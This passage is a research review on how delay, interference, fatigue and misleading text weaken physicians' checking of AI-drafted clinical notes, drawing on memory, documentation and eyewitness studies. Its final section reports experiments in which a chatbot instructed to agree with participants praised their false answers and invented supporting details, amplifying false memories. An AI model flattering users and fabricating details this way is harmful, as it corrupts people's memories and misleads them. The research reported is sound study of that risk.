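| 1 hour | 1% | 9% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 4% | 20% | 38% |
| 1 day | 17% | 36% | 46% |
| 1 week | 43% | 51% | 55% |
| 30 days | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Changing the units changes the answer because the 1 in the formula stands for one day in the first column, one hour in the second and one minute in the third. This 1 sets how soon the steep part of the curve ends. A complete formula would replace (1 + *t*) with (1 + *t*/*τ*), where *τ* has to be measured. Two data points can't determine three unknowns, so Stafford's figures don't show how much is lost by waiting a day. They are consistent with a loss of a sixth or of nearly half.

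Other experiments hint at which column is closest. In *Combatting rumors around the French election*, people who read a fact-checking article recalled 19% of its content immediately and 9% a week later. That is a loss of 53%, which is closest to the columns for hours and minutes. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, the number of correct details fell by 45% between one day and six weeks. For that period, the curve in hours predicts a fall of 40%, the curve in days 56%, and the curve in minutes 27%.

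In *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits across word lists*, by contrast, people recalled 43% of the words after five minutes, 35% after two days and 29% after a week. They recalled 19% less after two days than after five minutes, a smaller drop than any of the three curves predicts. But everyone in that experiment had already recalled the list once, which probably slowed the forgetting. The curve in hours therefore looks like the best guess for a conversation that nobody has gone over since it happened. On that curve, about a third of the recallable detail is gone after a day. This is a rough guess, since none of these three experiments used conversations.

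#### What studies of faces add

Researchers have timed forgetting in more detail for faces, because the police need to know how long a witness can recognise a suspect. Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues (2008), in *Forgetting the Once-Seen Face*, pooled 53 tests with 5,405 participants and compared the shortest and longest delay in each. Longer delays made recognition worse by an average of 0.37 standard deviations (equivalent to a correlation of 0.18), which is a small to medium effect.

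Twenty-two of the 53 tests showed no effect or a slight improvement with delay. The true effect is probably somewhat larger than the average, because the researchers entered a zero whenever a paper reported only that its result was not significant. Still, results vary so much that a hospital running a small trial, comparing same-day and next-week reviews by a hundred people, could easily find no difference and wrongly conclude that waiting does no harm.

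Deffenbacher and colleagues also fitted a formula by the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren to 11 sets of results:

$$m = L\,t^{-D}e^{-It}$$

In this formula, *m* is the strength of the memory after *t* seconds and *L* is its initial strength. *D* describes fading with time, which is fastest at the beginning. *I* describes interference from similar things the person comes across later, which matters more at long delays. A *D* of 0.025 suited ten of the 11 sets. With that value and the lowest value used for *I*, the memory of a face keeps about 81% of its initial strength after an hour, 75% after a day, 69% after a week and 59% after 30 days.

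If the interference term also applies to conversations, a physician who sees six more patients with back pain that afternoon will forget the first visit faster than one who goes home. The number of similar visits in between might then matter as well as the hours elapsed.

Memory may not fade along a smooth curve. *Temporal Dynamics of Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports two experiments in which people saw a face and tried to pick it out of a lineup after delays ranging from one minute to 90 days. Performance fell quickly in the first hour, stayed nearly level from one hour to one day, and then fell more gradually up to 90 days. Neither formula above can produce that level stretch.

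The plateau may not be completely flat. An experiment by Wixted and Ebbesen, one of those Deffenbacher and colleagues used, measured how well people could tell faces they had seen from new ones. Their score fell from 2.01 after an hour to 1.75 after a day, a drop of 13%, and then to 1.46 after a week. (Guessing would score 0.) A simple power function fitted those results very well. Both studies still suggest that most of the first day's loss happens early.

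If memory for conversations fades like memory for faces, the best time to check a note is within minutes of the visit, before the next patient. A physician who misses that chance would lose fairly little by waiting until the evening. But people recognise a face as a whole, while a conversation contains hundreds of separate details, so waiting from lunch until evening may do more harm to the check of a clinic note than to an identification in a lineup.

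### Which errors become undetectable first

The memory research suggests that reviewers first lose the ability to notice omissions, then small distortions, and finally gross fabrications. This order is an inference, because the experiments tested what people remembered without having them check summaries.

Checking for omissions should come first because it depends most on unaided recall, which tends to fade faster than the ability to answer questions or recognise what happened. Over a week, readers of the fact-checking article lost 53% of what they could recall, whereas accuracy on Spearing and Wade's questions fell by 27%. In *Decoding episodic autobiographical memory in naturalistic virtual reality*, participants freely recalled about 54% of the events after a month but recognised 88% of them. The researchers had tested them repeatedly, so both figures are probably higher than they would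 be for a physician who hasn't thought about the visit since.

The physician should be able to catch small distortions, such as one tablet instead of two, for somewhat longer, because the wrong detail is on the page and prompts her to compare it with her memory. But this only works while she remembers what she said, and in Kintsch and colleagues' analysis that kind of memory had weakened within four days.

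A gross fabrication contradicts the basic situation. If the note said she had injected the man's knee, she would probably still object several weeks later, because she would only need to remember that he came about his back. "Denies chest pain" is also a fabrication, but it fits the visit so well that she would need a much more specific memory to reject it. It probably becomes undetectable at about the same time as the halved dose, or sooner.

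There are good reasons to doubt parts of this order. Recognition is poor for details that a person barely noticed. In *Minimal memory for details in real life events*, Misra, Marconi and colleagues (2018) recorded people for an hour as they walked set routes, and later asked them to tell video clips of their own walk from other clips. The participants did only slightly better than chance. A physician might be equally poor at recognising the name of a pharmacy that the patient mentioned in passing.

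Changes in wording may also become hard to notice sooner than omissions do. If a patient said his tablets "might" be helping and the note records that they are, the physician could forget the "might" within an hour. Striking omissions may stay noticeable longest, because people tend to remember surprising remarks better than routine ones. If the aspirin reaction had put the man in hospital, the physician might still notice weeks later that the note didn't mention it.

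Despite these doubts, the order is a reasonable guide for a physician who has two minutes after a visit and plans to finish the review that evening. She should spend the two minutes looking for what is missing from the summary. She can compare the dose with the prescription later, but there may be no other record of a remark about aspirin.

Testing the prediction would require seeded errors, which are mistakes that researchers put into a summary on purpose. The researchers would randomly assign each person who witnessed a real conversation to check its summary ten minutes, a day, a week or a month later. Outside reviewers would check the same summaries so that the researchers could calculate the witness advantage at each delay.

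The useful measure would be the time this advantage takes to fall to half its ten-minute value, calculated separately for each type of error. Counting lost detections would be misleading, because witnesses may find so few omissions at the start that the count could barely fall. If the advantage for omissions lasted at least as long as the advantage for changed doses, the first part of the prediction would be wrong. If witnesses stopped noticing invented knee injections as quickly as changed doses, the last part would be wrong, and even the most obvious errors would need an early review.

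## How long reviews are delayed in practice, and what it costs

Memory research supports checking a note within minutes of the visit, but many clinicians wait much longer. In the Davis pilot, physicians typically checked AI-drafted notes about four hours after the visit. For other medical records, the delay ranges from 15 minutes to more than a week.

People can delay recording even a single number. *Study finds delays in nurses entering patient data in electronic health records* describes University of Minnesota research on how long nurses at 10 hospitals took to enter patients' pain scores after asking for them. The data cover 6,414 nurses from January 2013 to January 2014. Mean delays ranged from 16 to 33 minutes and were longer at larger hospitals. Nurses entered scores for severe pain after an average of 17 minutes and scores of no pain after an average of 48 minutes. Some were too busy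 to enter scores sooner, and others saved up several patients' scores to enter together. In a survey, 4% of the nurses who replied said they relied on memory alone until they entered the scores. The researchers did not measure whether the late scores were accurate.

Hospital rules allow much longer delays. Under Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Clinical Documentation Requirements*, last updated in April 2026, clinicians have 24 hours to finish an emergency note and four business days for an outpatient note. A surgeon who writes a brief note before the patient moves to another area has 24 hours to finish the full operative report. The hospital treats any record as delinquent after 14 days.

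### When clinicians sign AI-drafted notes

An AI scribe can draft a note in less than a minute, but the clinician decides when to read it. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 emergency departments in one US health system. After the main rollout in March 2025, clinicians finished AI-drafted notes an average of 21.3 hours after deciding whether to admit or discharge the patient, compared with 24.9 hours for notes without the AI.

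Those three and a half hours probably make little difference to memory. On the rough hourly curve in the previous section, a person has lost about 35% of her initial recall after 21.3 hours and about 36% after 24.9. She would lose about 19% in the first three and a half hours after the visit.

Outpatient clinics vary more. Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, followed 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania. With a scribe, they closed 72.4% of appointments on the same day, up from 66.2%. One said the drafted history could be so inaccurate that it needed checking almost immediately, while the visit was still fresh in memory. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a larger improvement among 66 primary care clinicians who volunteered to use a scribe. Fifty days after starting, their odds of closing a note late had fallen by 66%.

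Delays were far longer at Vanderbilt's clinics for children with cancer and blood disorders. Talman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology*, found that six regular users closed fewer than 10% of their AI-drafted notes on the same day and fewer than half within a week. More than half of the notes therefore stayed open longer than the four business days the hospital's rules now allow. The scribe does not seem to have caused the delays, since AI-drafted notes closed about as promptly as others after the researchers adjusted for the clinician, the length of the appointment and the time of day. One clinician produced 293 of the 414 AI-drafted notes, so the figures may largely reflect that person's habits.

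Signing times can exaggerate the review delay. One of the Vanderbilt clinicians finished writing on the day of the visit but kept notes open until complex laboratory results came back. Someone could also read a draft carefully hours before signing it. The time to signing is therefore an upper limit on the review delay. None of these four studies measured whether late reviewers missed more errors.

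### What delay does to a time stamp

Operating rooms allow a cleaner test, because an observer can note exactly when something happened. Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, placed observers in the operating rooms of a Wisconsin children's hospital in the summer of 2023. They compared the observers' times for six events, such as the first incision, with the times nurses entered in the record. They counted an entry as wrong if it was more than 60 seconds off. Of 1,217 entries, 17% were wrong, and the error rate rose with the delay:

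| Delay before the nurse made the entry | Share of entries that were wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| 1–10 minutes | 26.9% |
| 11–20 minutes | 36.2% |
| More than 20 minutes | 38.4% |

The jump after "none" probably occurs because a nurse who makes the entry as the surgeon cuts can read the time off a clock, while one who makes it five minutes later has to estimate it. It probably doesn't mean that people forget a quarter of everything within ten minutes. The much smaller rise from 26.9% to 38.4% is a better indication of the effect of further waiting.

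Delay also can't be the whole explanation. When nurses were late recording the time-out, the team's last safety check before surgery, the average delay was 6.8 minutes, compared with 5.9 minutes for the end of the operation. But the published counts imply that at most 18% of the late time-out entries were wrong, compared with at least 44% of the late entries for the end of the operation. Staff may be busy counting instruments at the end, and it may also be harder to say exactly when an operation finishes.

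Delays and errors also varied by type of surgery. Nurses made 71% of their entries late and got 34% wrong in orthopaedic operations, compared with 37% and 9% in gastroenterology. Orthopaedic operations involve more equipment and more people, which could cause both the delays and the errors, so Bradley and colleagues say their results can't establish that delay caused the errors.

The study suggests that exact details quickly become less reliable when someone has to reconstruct them during busy work. A time to the minute is an exact detail, more like the paracetamol dose in the back-pain note than the man's reason for coming.

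### Errors that prompt review may not prevent

Two studies that compared medical notes with what happened in the room suggest that forgetting does not cause most of the errors, and so that writing notes promptly would not fix most of them. However, neither study measured how long the clinician waited before writing each note.

In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine emergency physicians in training through 180 patient encounters. The physicians thought the study was about how they spent their time. Their notes listed which body systems, such as the heart or the digestive system, they had asked about and examined. The median note listed 14 systems as asked about, while the audio recordings supported five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems that physicians said they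 had asked about, and the observers confirmed 53.2% of the examination entries they could check.

More than half of the notes contained a blanket statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they excluded these statements, the recordings confirmed 54.2% of the systems listed.

Forgetting alone would not explain the pattern of unsupported entries. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, the observers could not confirm 5% of the recorded examinations of the abdomen and genital area, compared with 82% of those of the ears, nose and throat. The physicians had mostly done the examinations relevant to the complaint, and others had been added to their notes. Berdahl and colleagues point to text that the software fills in automatically, and to US payment rules that have tied reimbursement to documentation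 since 1995.

Human scribes usually write during the visit or soon after it, so they should reduce errors due to forgetting. One of the two hospitals used scribes for nearly every encounter and the other used none. But observers confirmed about the same share of examination entries in encounters with scribes (53.6%) as in those without (52.8%). The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

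*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, 2024) reports a similar comparison for 49 video-recorded visits to US veterans' clinics. Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that reviewers could not find in the transcript. Notes also left out much of what patients brought up. A psychological or social issue appeared in 92% of notes when the clinician raised it, but in only 45% when the patient did.

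Forgetting may explain some of these omissions, but it doesn't explain the inaccuracies well. On topics the patient raised, 31 of the 49 notes matched the transcript, but only 21 did on topics the clinician raised. People usually remember their own side of a conversation better, so forgetting should produce the opposite result. Templates would explain the difference more easily, because their ready-made text mostly covers what clinicians ask about. Weiner also considers templates a likely contributor.

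Weiner measured how promptly 11 clinicians usually finished their notes, using the share each had finished within 24 hours over the previous six months. The researchers saw no clear relationship between that share and the quality of the notes in the study. This is weak evidence either way, because there were so few clinicians and the study didn't record the delay for the notes it assessed.

A physician may approve a stock phrase like "denies chest pain" as readily five minutes after the visit as five days after. An organisation that speeds up reviews could therefore see little improvement in its notes and wrongly conclude that memory doesn't matter.

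These studies also differ from the review of an AI draft in what delay affects. When a person writes a note late, forgetting makes the note itself worse. An AI scribe writes its draft from the recording, so delay weakens only the check. Some of the Vanderbilt clinicians said that drafts helped them recall what had been discussed when they finished notes later.

### Longer delays: hospital stays and source code

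Surveys can test memory over months if there are records to check the answers against. *Investigating the effect of recall period on estimates of inpatient out-of-pocket expenditure* compared what households in Vietnam reported about hospital stays with the providers' records. People were more likely to leave out a stay when asked about the past 12 months than about the past six. They placed 70% of stays in the correct month. The length of the recall period had no clear effect on how closely reported costs matched the providers' figures.

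In this study, delay mainly made people leave things out, which fits the laboratory finding that people forget details faster than they invent them. A hospital stay is a major event, yet a household member can forget that it happened. Still, six months is much longer than any reasonable wait to review a clinic note.

Programmers face a similar problem when they return to code they wrote earlier. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), asked 60 open-source developers to choose a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, rate how well they knew it. The researchers compared the ratings with a formula based on the work of the 19th-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

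$$R = e^{-t/s}$$

Here *R* is the share remembered after *t* days and *s* is the strength of the memory. If *s* is 3, a developer remembers 72% after one day, 37% after three days and 10% after a week. This curve falls by the same proportion every day, unlike the power function in the previous section. Psychologists still disagree about which shape is right. *Breaks and Code Quality* (2023) cites a 28-day experiment by Averell and Heathcote in which exponential curves fitted best.

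Krüger and colleagues found that the formula applied only partly, because familiarity depended on more than time. Developers knew a file better if they had edited it often or had written more of it themselves, but keeping track of other people's changes had no measurable relationship with familiarity. A programmer who supervises an AI agent may write little of the code and mostly follow the agent's changes, so she might know the code poorly even on the day the agent finishes.

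The study probably understates forgetting, because the researchers excluded people whose answers about the file's length or the date of their last edit were far from the truth, and some of those people had presumably forgotten the most. The remaining ratings were also self-assessments. In *What developers (care to) recall*, Krüger and Hebig's interview study of smaller systems, developers rated their own knowledge lower as they reflected on the system. They were better at recalling what they considered important, such as the overall design and what a piece of code was for. Developers may therefore be able to spot a mistake about the purpose of a change in an agent's report for longer than a mistake about a detail.

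### Late judgments in English courts

English courts have had to decide how much weight to give an old memory. A trial judge hears witnesses in person, while appeal judges usually work from a transcript. The trial judge is like a witness reviewer of the testimony, and the appeal judges are like source-holding reviewers. Appeal judges normally defer to the trial judge on which witnesses to believe.

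The leading example is *Goose v Wilson Sandford & Co & Anor* (1998), a dispute over gemstones decided by Gibson, Brooke and Mummery. A Lincolnshire farmer had sued a firm of accountants after a failed scheme to buy farms in France with a man who turned out to be a convicted fraudster. The trial judge heard four people describe a meeting in September 1984, about ten years earlier. One remembered that the gemstones were supposed to be worth more than the other partners' contributions and thought someone had mentioned £90,000 in tax, but he could not remember exactly what each adviser had said. Another was sure the gemstones had come up but did not remember the £90,000.

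The trial judge then took about 20 months to give his decision. In a passage quoted in *Nuttal & Anor v Kerr & Anor*, the appeal judges held that because of the delay they had to look "with especial care" at any disputed finding of fact. They explained that seeing and hearing the witnesses ordinarily gives a judge an advantage that is likely to be decisive.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *delays in giving judgment* (2011), a serious delay reduces the importance of that advantage but does not automatically make a judgment unsafe. In the *Nuttal* case, for example, the judge gave his decision 18 months after the last written submissions and about 20 months after the oral hearing ended, according to the Law Gazette. The losing side appealed on the grounds that the delay had affected his recollection of crucial evidence, but the appeal failed. An earlier ruling quoted in the case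 warned against overturning delayed judgments too readily, since the winning party might have won even without the delay.

Judges can also rely on more than memory. In *Cobham v Frett* (2000), the Privy Council observed that experienced judges are likely to note their impressions of witnesses during a trial. A physician who uses an AI scribe may have no notes of her own.

English judgments are usually due within three months, but that limit is weak evidence of how long memory lasts. Wiggin's *Justice delayed is justice denied* reports that the Court of Appeal called a 22-month delay "inexcusable", citing public and business confidence in the courts among its reasons. The courts in these cases reasoned about memory, but nobody tested the judges' recall.

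The courts' approach would still work well for AI summaries. If a physician signs a note three weeks late, the hospital doesn't have to discard it. But if the patient later disputes the dose, someone should look more closely at any other evidence.

### Time, other patients and fatigue

Suppose the physician sees 21 patients in a day, starting at eight, and reviews all the notes at five. By then the first visit is nearly nine hours old, she has seen 20 other patients since, and she is tired. Any of these could make her miss an error, and the studies of delay rarely separate them.

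Interference from similar visits can speed up forgetting and also make her confuse one patient with another. If three of the later patients also had back pain, she may remember that someone reacted badly to aspirin but not which patient it was. Simple forgetting should make her miss errors, but interference could also lead her to "correct" an accurate line with a detail from another patient. The nurses who saved up several patients' pain scores ran the same risk unless they wrote the scores down.

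The operating-room errors probably had little to do with other patients, because the nurses were usually recording the operation in front of them. But they had a lot else to keep track of. Bradley and colleagues counted an average of 253 items nurses could click to document each operation.

Fatigue affects the reviewer's attention as well as her memory. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* timed the documentation of 68 orthopaedic visits. Editing an AI draft took an average of 66 seconds for morning visits and 45 seconds for afternoon visits, a drop of 32%. When physicians produced their own documentation, the time fell by only 9%, from 85 to 78 seconds. Tired physicians may have skimmed the afternoon drafts, or those drafts may have needed fewer changes, and nobody counted the errors that remained after editing.

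AI scribes may lead clinicians to do some of their checking after hours, when they are tired. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, clinicians who used a scribe spent about 73 seconds less per patient on documentation during their shift, but nine seconds more after it. I.M. Matters describes primary care clinicians who did 32% more after-hours work ten days after they started using a scribe, but 42% less than before by day 50. According to AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence’s ambient AI*, researchers who studied the Providence health system suspect that clinicians there initially checked AI notes after hours and later spent less time doing so. The later drop in after-hours work could mean that clinicians had started to check notes sooner, or that they were checking them less.

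A deadline affects these problems differently depending on how the hospital words it:

| Rule | Elapsed time | Similar patients in between | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign within 24 hours | At most a day | Possibly a whole day's patients | May get worse if the work moves to the evening |
| Check before going home | Up to a working day | Possibly a whole day's patients | Likely to be high |
| Check before the next patient | Minutes | None | Lower for morning visits, but she may have to rush |
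| Check the next morning | Most of a day | Everyone she saw later that day | Lower if she has slept well |

A deadline in hours therefore limits elapsed time but not the number of patients seen before the review. The physician who reviews 21 notes at five o'clock meets every time limit that Vanderbilt sets for outpatient and emergency notes, but by then she has seen 20 other patients whom she could confuse with the first. Checking each note before seeing the next patient removes that interference and most of the delay. Neither rule prevents fatigue, which depends on her workload and on whether the hospital gives her time to check during the working day.

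A hospital could test whether elapsed time, interference or fatigue does the most harm by planting errors in the notes and comparing two kinds of visit. If a physician checks the last visit of the day the next morning, about 16 hours may have passed, but she has slept and has seen no other patients since. If she checks the first visit of the day at five o'clock that afternoon, only nine hours have passed, but she has seen 20 other patients and is tired. If she catches more of the planted errors in the notes that waited overnight, interference or fatigue is doing more harm than the extra hours, and a shorter deadline that sends her back to her notes each evening could make the reviews worse.

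## How reading the draft changes the memory used to check it

Time, other patients and fatigue can weaken the physician's memory before she opens the draft note, and reading the draft can then change what she remembers. People who read or hear a false detail after an event tend to remember it as part of the event. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) set the pattern for most later studies. Students watched 30 slides in which a red Datsun stopped at an intersection, turned right and hit a pedestrian. Half of them saw a stop sign there and half saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun at the stop sign (or, for other students, the yield sign). About 20 minutes later they saw pairs of slides and chose the one they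 had seen before. Among students whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

When a physician reviews an AI draft, the visit is the event and the draft is the later account. She takes the memory test as she reads, because she has to judge each line against what she remembers. She may take it again weeks later, if the patient complains or a colleague asks what dose she recommended. An error she misses in the draft can therefore also distort her later answer.

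In a larger experiment with 648 students, the memory test came up to a week after the slides. Among misled students, 46% chose the right sign if they had answered the misleading questions straight after the slides, compared with 31.5% if they had answered them just before the test. Loftus and colleagues suggest that a weak memory is easier to alter. But the late questions were also fresher in students' minds at the test, and the experiment did not vary the delay before the questions separately from the delay after them. A physician who opens a draft days after a visit and judges it immediately has both a weaker memory of the visit and a fresh memory of the draft.

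Written accounts can have the same effect as questions. In another of the experiments, 80 people read a three-paragraph description of the slides, supposedly written by someone who had much more time to look at them. They chose the right detail 70.8% of the time when the description left it out, and 55.3% when the description got it wrong.

Later research supports the basic finding. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) repeated the larger experiment online with a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto. People who read a misleading statement from another witness again reported the correct sign less often. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies with 59,079 participants. The average effect was fairly large, about 0.74 standard deviations, but varied widely between studies.

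Most lines in a draft are correct, and reading them helps the reader remember what happened. In the 648-student experiment, students whose question named the right sign did better than those whose question mentioned no sign, who were only guessing after two days. But refreshing memory this way may make omissions even harder to catch. If the draft leaves out the aspirin reaction, it doesn't replace the physician's memory of it with something false, but it does refresh her memory of everything else, so the visit may seem complete without the aspirin remark.

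### Noticing the difference

Many people who read a false detail do not adopt it. Psychologists explain this mainly by discrepancy detection, in which readers notice that an account differs from their own memory of the event and can then reject the false detail. Readers who miss the difference may adopt the detail.

*Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* (Tousignant, Hall and Loftus, 1986) reports four experiments that tested this with 570 students. The students watched slides of a man stealing a woman's wallet, then read a 15-sentence account that they believed a graduate student had written. In two of the experiments, the account contained one error, giving the victim's friend black hair instead of red. Right afterwards, an experimenter asked the students whether they had noticed any differences from the slides.

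Few people mentioned the hair. Among those who read at their own pace, 12% of the slower half and 2% of the faster half did. The slower readers took about 10.4 seconds per sentence and the faster ones 7.8, a difference of about 40 seconds over the whole account. In another experiment, 11% of people told to read slowly mentioned the hair, and none of those told to read quickly did.

Forgetting the friend's hair explains only part of this. In another of the experiments, some students read an account that did not mention her hair colour, and 26% of them chose the wrong colour from two options. Since a guesser is right half the time, this suggests that about half of them remembered it. Yet the published percentages imply that only 13 of the 210 people who read the false description reported the difference. Many of the rest probably remembered the right colour but did not compare it with the text.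 However, they were judging the writing style, so a physician who knows to look for errors should do better.

Slow reading also protected memory in the last experiment, where 63% of people told to read slowly later chose the right hair colour, compared with 48% of those told to read quickly. But noticing the error may not explain the whole gain. If 11% of the slow readers noticed it and all of them answered correctly, while the rest did no better than the fast readers, only about 54% would have been right. Some people may have noticed the error without being able to report it, or slow reading may help in other ways. With 90 people in each group, chance could also account for some of the gap.

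Tousignant and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of attention may be the most dangerous. A reader who barely looks at a false line may not take it in, and one who studies it may reject it, but one who reads just closely enough to understand it may absorb it. If they are right, a physician who signs a note without reading it lets the error into the record but keeps her own memory of the visit. A physician who skims the note may miss the error and also come to remember it as true.

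Noticing an error can strengthen the original memory. Putnam, Sungkhasettee and Roediger (2017), in *When Misinformation Improves Memory*, showed people slides, gave them an account with false details, and asked in the memory test whether any details had changed. People recognised the original detail better than usual when they had noticed the change and still remembered it. So if the physician spots the halved dose and corrects it, she may remember the two tablets better than if the draft had never mentioned paracetamol. But people were not randomly assigned to notice the changes, so those who did may have remembered the slides better to begin with.

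Noticing one glaring error in a draft may not put a reader on guard against the rest. A physician who notices an absurd temperature of 13.7°C may still accept the wrong dose two lines later. In a 1979 experiment by Loftus, people rejected a blatantly false detail and then resisted subtler ones as well. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated the experiment in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, and neither result replicated, according to Loftus (2025) in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*.

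### Witnesses who check their own statements

The laboratory task closest to checking a draft comes from police research. In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) showed 101 people a short film of an assault and had them type a statement. The researchers secretly changed up to four details in each statement, such as a bystander's hair colour or whether the attacker pushed the victim to the ground. After a delay, the participants read the altered statement and answered questions about it.

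The researchers used three delays, with different people for each. After a month, people caught far fewer of the changes, but part of that drop has another cause. The researchers had replaced one of the details, a false location that most people noticed, with a change to how the bystanders left, which hardly anyone noticed. The last column of the table is recalculated from the published results and covers only the three details that stayed the same:

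| Delay before reading | Changes caught during the reading or interview | Same three details only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 74% | 76% |
| 48 hours | 75% | 70% |
| One month | 37% | 47% |

People caught some more changes later, when they read in a questionnaire that the researchers might have altered their statements. The 101 people raised only 23 false alarms in total. Between 97% and 99% of the details the researchers changed had been correct in the original statements, so people were missing changes to things they had once remembered accurately.

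A physician checking an AI draft would probably catch fewer distortions than these witnesses did after the same delay, because the witnesses had written the statements themselves and the interviewer asked them about each altered detail. On the other hand, nobody had told the witnesses to look for errors, and they had only watched a film, while the physician took part in the visit.

Earlier studies that Sagana and colleagues review had lower detection rates. In one, people checked a typed version of what they had said, and caught 55% of the changes after a day and 27.5% after two weeks. In another, where researchers told people to look for mistakes, those who read the statement aloud caught 71.6% of the false details, while those who listened to someone else read it caught 15%. A witness may therefore miss most of the errors when a police officer reads an AI-drafted statement aloud and asks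 whether it is correct.

People who miss a change can also come to remember the changed version. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments on this "memory blindness" that Cochran's group published in 2016. In one, people answered questions about slides of a theft and later saw their answers. The researchers had altered some of them, for example by changing a green jacket to a blue one. When people answered the questions again, their memories had shifted towards the altered answers.

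In the other experiment, people picked a thief from six photographs. The researchers later showed some of them a different face and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. More than half did not notice the switch. When these people saw the lineup again, 54% changed their choice, compared with 13% of those who had noticed. Most people who changed picked the face the researchers had falsely presented as their choice. Differences in memory before the switch probably explain some of this gap, because people who remembered the thief well were more likely to notice the switch.

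Cochran and colleagues see the same process in a murder case. Sheryl Hilde survived a shooting at a campsite in 2003. She twice failed to pick Samuel Lawson out of a lineup, but while she was medicated and unable to speak, police used leading questions to get her to identify him. She later had no memory of that interview, but after reviewing her answers, she came to remember Lawson as the gunman and testified that she "always knew it was him". A court convicted him in 2005, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014. Her injuries and the repeated questioning could also have distorted her memory, so we can't tell from this case how much the written record contributed.

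### Remembering the note instead of the visit

Suppose the physician misses the halved dose and signs the note. A week later the patient's pharmacist calls, and the physician remembers "500 mg, up to four times a day". She may be remembering the note, but it could feel like a memory of the visit. Working out where a memory came from, which psychologists call source monitoring, gets harder with time because the sights and sounds that mark a memory as firsthand fade, leaving something much like the memory of a text.

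Frost, Ingraham and Wilson (2002), in *Why misinformation is more likely to be recognised over time*, showed people slides of a maintenance man stealing money from an office and gave them a written account containing false details. After ten minutes, people accepted 30% of the false details. They said they had seen 11% in the slides and read 19% in the account. After a week, they accepted 38%, and now said they had seen 25% in the slides and read only 16% in the account. A second experiment produced much the same pattern, even though the researchers told people just before the test that some of the account was wrong.

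The delay does not always have this effect. In *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details*, Shah and Knott (2023) showed 48 people pictures of an assault, a cemetery and a restaurant, followed by false details about each. The false details affected memory for all three scenes after ten minutes, but only for the assault after a week. An ordinary back-pain visit is more like the restaurant, so the physician's memory of it may suffer less than a police officer's memory of a violent arrest. Both studies were small and do not settle the question.

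Repetition can make the effect stronger. In *The history of an idea*, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which people were more likely to accept a false detail after encountering it three times than after encountering it once. Details in a clinical note are often repeated, as when a referral letter copies the dose. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues also report that people with exceptionally detailed memories of their own lives were just as susceptible as anyone else, so a hospital can't solve the problem by picking reviewers with good memories.

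If the physician and the patient both read the draft and then remember the advice as one tablet, they may both be repeating the draft rather than confirming it independently. Their agreement would be much better evidence if at least one of them had described the advice before reading the draft.

### Experiments with AI

Recent experiments have tested whether AI systems can create false memories in the same way. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One mentioned a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. People answered in a written survey, to a chatbot that followed a script, or to a generative chatbot that the researchers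 had instructed to agree with them. If someone accepted that there was a car, the generative chatbot praised the answer and invented details about what the camera had probably recorded.

The table shows the share of the five false details that people accepted:

| How people answered the misleading questions | Soon afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Did not answer them | 10.8% | 20.4% |
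| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The generative chatbot had the largest effect, and still did a week later. But over that week, the gap between its users and people who never saw the misleading questions shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the second group's answers got worse. They may have forgotten the video, and the first memory test may also have suggested false details to them.

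Unlike this chatbot, an ordinary faulty summary does not praise the reader for agreeing or invent further details to support an error. People accepted about ten percentage points fewer of the false details when the scripted chatbot asked the same questions without that encouragement, so the encouragement accounts for a good part of the effect. A reviewer also knows that her job is to find mistakes, whereas the researchers told these participants that the study was about what happens when people watch video of a crime.

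The misleading questions also mentioned the car only as background, while asking about the camera. Tousignant and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a false detail about a moustache was more convincing when mentioned in passing than when the question was about the moustache itself. A summary that states "the robbers arrived by car" makes the error easy to see, but summaries can also mention details in passing. "Continue paracetamol 500 mg as discussed" draws attention to the instruction to continue, and the reader may hardly look at the dose.

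In a later experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Participants then read an AI-written summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. Some summaries and chatbots were honest, and others mixed in false points. People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories. The misleading summary also led to more false memories, but Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* that the increase was slight and could have been due to chance.

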